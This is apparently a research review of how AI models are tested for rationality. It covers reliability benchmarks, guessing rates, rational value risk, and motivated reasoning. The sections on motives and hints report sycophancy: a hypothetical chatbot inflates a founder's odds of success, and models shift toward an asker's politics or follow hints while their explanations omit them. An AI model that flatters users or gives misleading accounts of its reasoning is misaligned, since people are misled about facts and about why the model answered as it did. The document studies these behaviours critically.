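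Which axioms a model should satisfy is also debatable. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a 50% chance of winning and a similar bet with unknown odds, and it strongly preferred the known odds. Many people do the same, but consistently preferring known odds can violate expected utility theory. Someone who prefers them whether the unknown bet is on red or on black is acting as if each colour had less than a 50% chance. Some theorists consider this reasonable caution, and Andrews points out that weaker axioms permit it and have their own tests.

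### Right once and right every time

Accuracy tests need an answer key, and most report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also measures how often a model is right on every try. Its 544 questions are easy for people. For example, one task is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

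| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16 if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column, calculated from the first, shows the results we would expect if errors occurred at random. The models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

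The errors cluster on particular questions more than on particular skills. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, and most families with any failure had only one troublesome question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions produced almost no failures. A user who sees a model count mugs correctly in one picture therefore has less reason than they might think to expect a correct count in the next.

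The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the writing process. People got 90.8% of the original questions right. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how many people would get all 16 right.

More reasoning improved reliability, but mostly on tasks that a model can work through in words or symbols. With low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 right in 55% of the families on mathematics and rule-following. With high effort, the share rose to 97.5%. On visual questions, it rose only from 67% to 70%. Similarly, working longer helped the students in Nairobi only on problems they already had the means to solve.

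### Guessing

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of 3,000 factual questions that scores accuracy separately from how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. The firm calls the second score the "hallucination rate". It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions.

Even leading models can differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did this on 88% of the questions it did not get right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 48%.

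A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly, since declining every question would give it a rate of zero. In a September 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct answers.

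How often a model should guess depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, declining to answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −*c*. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above *c* / (1 + *c*). If mistakes do no harm, the model should always guess, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50%, and if it does four times as much, the threshold is 80%.

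The same trade-off affects which model to use. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60% on the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and has a guessing rate of 4%. The first gives 18 wrong answers and the second gives 2. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the first model scores 52 and the second 48. If a wrong answer loses two points, the first scores 34 and the second 46. Someone brainstorming company names might prefer the first model, and a pharmacist checking a dose should prefer the second.

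### Questionnaires made for people

Researchers have also given models the tests that psychologists use on people. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled dozens of these tests, covering psychology, reasoning, economics and games, and compared the scores of older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, with published human scores. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were highly rational overall and that larger ones were more rational.

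Some of the questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, for example by rating how much they enjoy hard thinking. These ratings are useful for studying people because researchers have checked that they correlate with other behaviour. Researchers can't assume the same correlation for a language model, which may produce a rating because similar sentences were common in its training text or because its developers trained it to sound modest. In the study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated themselves as less inclined than people to think hard, yet they scored higher than people on the Cognitive Reflection Test. All the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rated themselves, and most also rated themselves as more spontaneous and more avoidant.

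The games raise a different problem, which is how to define rational play. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, so Zhou and colleagues scored betrayal as rational. In games that continue indefinitely, they gave high scores to players who cooperated well. Most models scored below people in the first group of games and above them in the second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first group was too complex for the models. But a model trained to cooperate would show the same pattern even if it found neither group difficult.

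Tests with right and wrong answers carry over better to AI systems, because the correct answer to the breast cancer problem is 8% whether a person or a model gives it. But famous problems are widely available online, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recall an answer without working it out. Changing a problem's details helps to reveal such recall. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied, the model had accepted a false premise or had missed a change to a familiar puzzle and answered the original version.

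Even when a model correctly answers a new problem, its success may not imply the other abilities it would imply in a person. An employer who sees an applicant solve a hard logic puzzle can reasonably assume that the applicant can also count the keys on a ring. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. A high score on a reasoning test designed for people is therefore poor evidence that a model can do what people with the same score find easy.

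## Limited processing and motivated reasoning in AI systems

A language model can give a wrong answer because the problem was too hard for it, because its training text lacked the facts, or because training left it with a tendency to give that kind of answer. These causes roughly match the three explanations of the founder's 80%. Limited processing is the easiest to apply to a language model, since engineers can count its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the tokens (pieces of words) it may produce before answering. It is less clear what a motive would be in a language model.

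### What a motive could be in a trained model

Suppose the founder describes the company to a chatbot and asks whether it will succeed. The evidence supports 20%, and the chatbot gives that figure to a neutral stranger who asks the same question. But it tells the founder 50%, because people rated encouraging answers higher during training. Training has had the same effect as a motive term that multiplies the odds by 4. The chatbot has a trained pull towards an answer, meaning it is disposed to give that answer more often than the evidence warrants. A felt wish would also require a conscious desire for the company to succeed.

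Philosophers disagree about whether a desire has to be felt. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositionalism, the view that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. On narrow versions, dispositions to act and to enter other mental states are enough, while wide versions also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. The chatbot's pull might count as a desire on a narrow version if it also affected which facts the chatbot looked up and what it advised the founder to do. On a wide version, no record of the chatbot's answers could settle whether the pull was a desire.

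In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) use "motivation" in a purely functional sense. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models rated coding tasks high and counting to a billion low. When a model consistently chose one task over another, its ratings in separate conversations averaged 12 points higher for the chosen task, on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling a model that a task was meaningless reduced its effort and the quality of its work, while encouragement and promised rewards had mixed effects.

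These ratings clearly predict behaviour, but a model could have learned both the ratings and the choices from human writing, since people write about coding with more enthusiasm than about counting. A preference for some tasks is also different from a directional motive, because "preferring" coding gives no reason to expect a model to get its sums wrong in one direction.

The closest thing to a directional motive in current models is probably a tendency to shift towards what the user seems to believe. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in models as a tendency to amplify the assumptions in a prompt even when they are false. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a similar tendency in six models answering political survey questions. When the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican, the models that had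 leaned furthest left shifted most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80 between initial lean and size of shift. A fixed attachment to left-wing conclusions should have made those models harder to move. However, six models is a very small sample, and the ones that started furthest left also had the most room to move right.

### Measuring the distance from the best answer

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measure how far a model's answers fall short of the best answers by the values it is meant to serve. They want to separate a model that has learned the wrong values from one that has learned the right values and still reasons badly. They call the shortfall *rational value risk*:

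rational value risk = E[U(answers from ideal reasoning)] − E[U(the model's answers)]

U scores an answer from 0 to 1, and E is the average over questions and over the answers a model might give to each.

To estimate it, Qian and He usually drew 64 answers per question. One of their tests was UltraFeedback, a collection of user requests that each come with a preferred answer. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each new answer with the preferred one three times. The new answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows the ideal reply to an open-ended request, so Qian and He used replies from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in. Those replies averaged 0.713 and Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 0.492, a gap of 0.221. For mathematics and programming, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the ideal is a perfect score.

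| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| User requests (UltraFeedback), outside judge | 0.221 | 0.122 |
| User requests (UltraFeedback), model judges itself | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 0.220 | 0.042 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.530 | 0.062 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.569 | 0.270 |
| Recent competition mathematics (MathArena) | 0.997 | 0.885 |

The gaps were smaller when the models judged their own answers. On another set of user requests, Qwen2.5-72B scored its own answers slightly above the supposedly ideal ones, for a gap of −0.002. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own responses.

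The number of questions limits the precision of these figures more than the number of answers sampled per question. For the 1,319 arithmetic problems, with 64 answers each, Qian and He's theorem bounds the error at about 0.096 with 95% confidence. About 0.085 of that comes from the limited number of questions and about 0.011 from the limited number of answers. This bound is very cautious, and a direct estimate from the data gives a margin of about 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

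Qian and He then followed one model, Tülu-3-8B, through three stages of training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour answers that judges had preferred, and finally to produce answers that a program could verify.

| Test | After imitation | After preferences | After verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests, outside judge | 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| School arithmetic | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
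| Harder mathematics | 0.724 | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| Programming | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.602 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

Training on preferences brought most of the improvement, except in programming, and nothing helped much with competition problems.

Taking the most common of several answers also narrowed the gap. On the harder mathematics, going from 2 answers to 32 reduced it from 0.451 to 0.212 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.333 to 0.182 for Tülu-3-8B. Such voting works when a model gets the right answer fairly often and spreads its mistakes over many wrong ones. It helped less on competition problems, perhaps because the right answer hardly ever appeared.

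Longer reasoning had a similar effect. With no reasoning allowed, Tülu-3-8B had a gap of 0.858 on the arithmetic problems. Allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the gap to 0.152, but raising the limit to 2,048 reduced it only to 0.123.

### When inability counts as irrationality

When the ideal is a perfect score, rational value risk is the share of wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.997 on competition mathematics means that it got almost everything wrong, as most people would. Calling this irrational makes the measure no different from an ordinary exam mark. The default limit of 1,024 tokens is also short for a competition problem, so the model may have made some of its errors because it ran out of tokens.

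Qian and He's formal definition is more reasonable than their tests. The definition compares a model with the best possible setting of its own parameters, which is close to comparing a machine's program with the best program that machine could run. But nobody can find that setting, and neither a perfect score nor a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is a good substitute for it when the model under test has 8 billion.

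The tests also don't capture the definition's distinction between bad reasoning and wrong values. Suppose training has taught a model to value short replies, but the outside judge prefers long ones. The model could act perfectly on its learned values and still show a large gap. Likewise, Tülu-3-8B may have improved on user requests after training on preferences because it reasoned better or because it had learned what judges like.

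A resource-bounded standard would instead ask what the same model could have done with the same resources, or whether more resources would have been worth their cost. Qian and He's results allow a rough version of both comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder mathematics:

| How the model answers | Share wrong | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, usual randomness | 53.0% | 1 |
| One answer, no randomness | 34.4% | About 1 |
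| Most common of 32 answers | 21.2% | About 32 |

Removing the randomness from the choice of each token prevents 18.6 errors per 100 questions and requires practically no extra computation. Under a resource-bounded standard, those errors are a clear failure, although whoever chose the setting is at fault. Qian and He describe the effect of randomness as small, which is true of the other two models they tested but hardly of this one. Voting prevents another 13.2 errors, but whether it is worth using depends on how much the extra computation costs. There is no evidence that this model could have avoided the remaining 21.2 errors.

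The same standard can excuse stopping early. Suppose a right answer to an arithmetic problem is worth 1 and Tülu-3-8B always uses its full allowance of tokens:

| Token limit | Share right | Net value if 1,000 tokens cost 0.01 | Net value if 1,000 tokens cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2% | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| 256 | 84.8% | 0.845 | **0.822** |
| 2,048 | 87.7% | **0.857** | 0.672 |

Of these limits, 256 is the best choice once 1,000 tokens cost more than about 0.016. At that limit, the model gets 15% of the problems wrong. Qian and He's measure counts all of those errors as irrational, although some were not worth the extra tokens needed to avoid them. As with people, whether such errors are irrational depends on how heavily we weigh the extra thinking against the gain in accuracy.

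Neither standard distinguishes computational explanations from motivational ones. A chatbot that says 50% to flatter the founder loses as many points as one that says 50% because it cannot calculate the probability.

### Answers chosen before the reasoning

One way to look for a motive is to compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs that a model was justifying an answer it had reached for other reasons. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. They asked each question first without a hint, then again with a hint favouring each possible answer in turn. The hint could be an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label marking one option as correct.

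Suppose a model picks A without a hint. If it switches to B when given a hint that favours B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call the response "motivated". If it stays with A despite that hint, the response is "resistant". If the hint favours A and the model picks A, the response is "aligned". They used a keyword search to identify and discard cases in which the written reasoning mentioned an expert's opinion or a label.

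They then trained *probes*, small separate programs that predict the category from the model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes could pick out motivated responses with a score of 65% to 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. In a narrower comparison between motivated and aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as a small language model that read all the written reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than the language model.

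In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, the probes could also identify the hinted option. On general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. This fits the idea that the model returns to the hinted answer just before giving it, but the probes show only that the information is present in the model's internal activity. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test whether changing that activity would change the answer.

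The name "motivated reasoning" is doubtful here, because following a hint can be sound. Suppose a model gives A a 40% chance and B, C and D 20% each. An expert who is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, says B. Bayesian updating raises B to 64%, so the model should switch. If its explanation then leaves out the expert, the fault is in the explanation, which misleads the reader about why the model chose B.

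The probes may also be detecting uncertainty. A hint can more easily change a model's answer when the model only slightly favours it, so signs that a question is hard would help predict a switch. Consistent with this explanation, the models switched more often on common-sense questions and resisted more often on algebra, where they could work out the answer. People's wishful thinking also shrank when they could count the dots, but a hint that works best when a model is uncertain is as much evidence of limited ability as of motivated reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they do not know which features the probes use, and that the results may not extend beyond multiple-choice questions with inserted hints.

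### Playing a partisan

Political personas seem to offer a more direct test. A researcher tells a model to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, gives it evidence and checks whether its answers shift as a partisan's would. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with left- or right-leaning personas diverged more in which persuasive messages they endorsed. The personas may have given the models a temporary motive, or the models may have imitated partisans, which requires knowing how partisans behave but not sharing their motives.

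Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared five models with 526 American voters from a 2019 deliberation project. The voters answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced policy briefings. The models played people with the same party, age, income and other characteristics, and also read briefings. Some questions asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether political opponents know too little or fail to think clearly.

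| Who answered | Change in hostility to opponents |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's personas became angrier after reading a fair briefing, but partisan motivated reasoning doesn't seem to explain the rise. It was largest among Independents, at 0.69, compared with 0.41 for Republicans and 0.37 for Democrats, although party loyalty should have affected Independents least.

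In a control condition, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile, by 0.75 points. That is more than three times the change in people who had read about policy and discussed it with one another. Much of the change in these models therefore has nothing to do with weighing arguments. The policy briefings also had an effect, raising GPT-5.1's hostility by 1.25 points and lowering Gemini's by 0.61 relative to the irrelevant articles.

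Wali and Tayyab's explanation is "self-sycophancy", meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona. They accept that behaviour alone cannot show whether this is a distinct process or just a set of learned associations. Unlike the people, who had held their opinions for years, the models also had no earlier opinion to defend, because Wali and Tayyab asked each question in isolation and allowed only a number as the answer.

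In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models, mostly without personas, using the prompts that had created motives in people. In one experiment, participants learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. No model's pattern of opinions closely followed the human one, and only three models answered often enough to be compared in all four experiments. This result is unsurprising, because a prompt about party loyalty should have little effect on a model with no party. A smaller check with demographic personas also failed to reproduce the human results, which is more informative.

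A model can match people's opinions without matching how those opinions change. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people became less confident in a religious belief after a trusted expert called its mechanism a mystery. Models playing those same people started with about the same confidence but did not lose any. On scientific beliefs, the models reacted to the same admission more strongly than people had.

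Evidence from inside a model is also consistent with imitation. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern of activity in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing the pattern while the model wrote changed the output, which provides the causal test that the study of hints lacked. But any system that can write convincingly as either party must represent the two differently, whether or not it favours one.

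The persona studies are better evidence that models imitate their assigned personas, often poorly, than that they have a motive. A partisan motive would explain neither the angry Independents nor the effect of the pasta articles. Someone who uses such a persona to screen evidence will get slanted results either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Changing the role should remove a bias that comes from imitation, but not one that training has built into the model.

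### A norm that steers the reasoning

The contrast between having a motive and imitating one assumes that people do something other than imitate, which Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) question in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They model a person as something like a language model that has learned from a culture and acts by completing the pattern "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Their theory has no built-in reward or utility for the person to maximise.

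They distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which have become habits through repetition and which people may be unable to put into words. In motivated reasoning, an implicit norm attached to a social identity guides the chain of thought. In their example, a supporter of gun control looks at the table of cities with and without it and sees that the raw numbers favour it. The supporter then remembers the explicit norm that one should compare proportions, but the proportions give the unwelcome answer. The supporter decides that the two groups of cities were probably too different to compare, an excuse that someone better at statistics could improve on, and returns to the raw numbers.

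Leibo and colleagues wrote the example themselves, so it shows how such reasoning might go but is not evidence that people reason this way. They also rely on the finding that numerical skill makes political bias worse, which Stagnaro and colleagues could not replicate. It is also hard to explain by social norms why people in Amsterdam misread a striped patch when one direction of tilt meant an electric shock.

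Based on their theory, Leibo and colleagues expect motivated chains of thought to become more biased as they grow longer, whereas errors from limited processing should usually shrink. Qian and He's arithmetic results fit the expectation about limited processing, since no identity was at stake and more reasoning helped. The only evidence on motivated reasoning is tentative and suggests the opposite of what the theory predicts. When Wali and Tayyab had Gemini reason step by step in an exploratory test, its answers no longer moved in the opposite direction from people's, though they still moved more than five times as far as people's did. A proper test on AI systems would vary the length of reasoning on the same problem, with and without a political identity attached.

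Leibo and colleagues also treat rationality itself as a norm. They argue that people reason rationally when they follow the standards of argument and evidence that their community enforces. Maximising expected utility is one such standard, which economists and engineers enforce. This may well describe how people learn to reason and why they criticise one another for reasoning badly. It works less well as a standard for judging answers, because a community that rewarded comparing the raw numbers would make the supporter's conclusion rational. Leibo and colleagues note that some communities, such as scientists, let feedback from the physical world decide what counts as correct. A city that chose its gun laws from the raw numbers would get that feedback in its crime figures, whatever its residents considered good reasoning.
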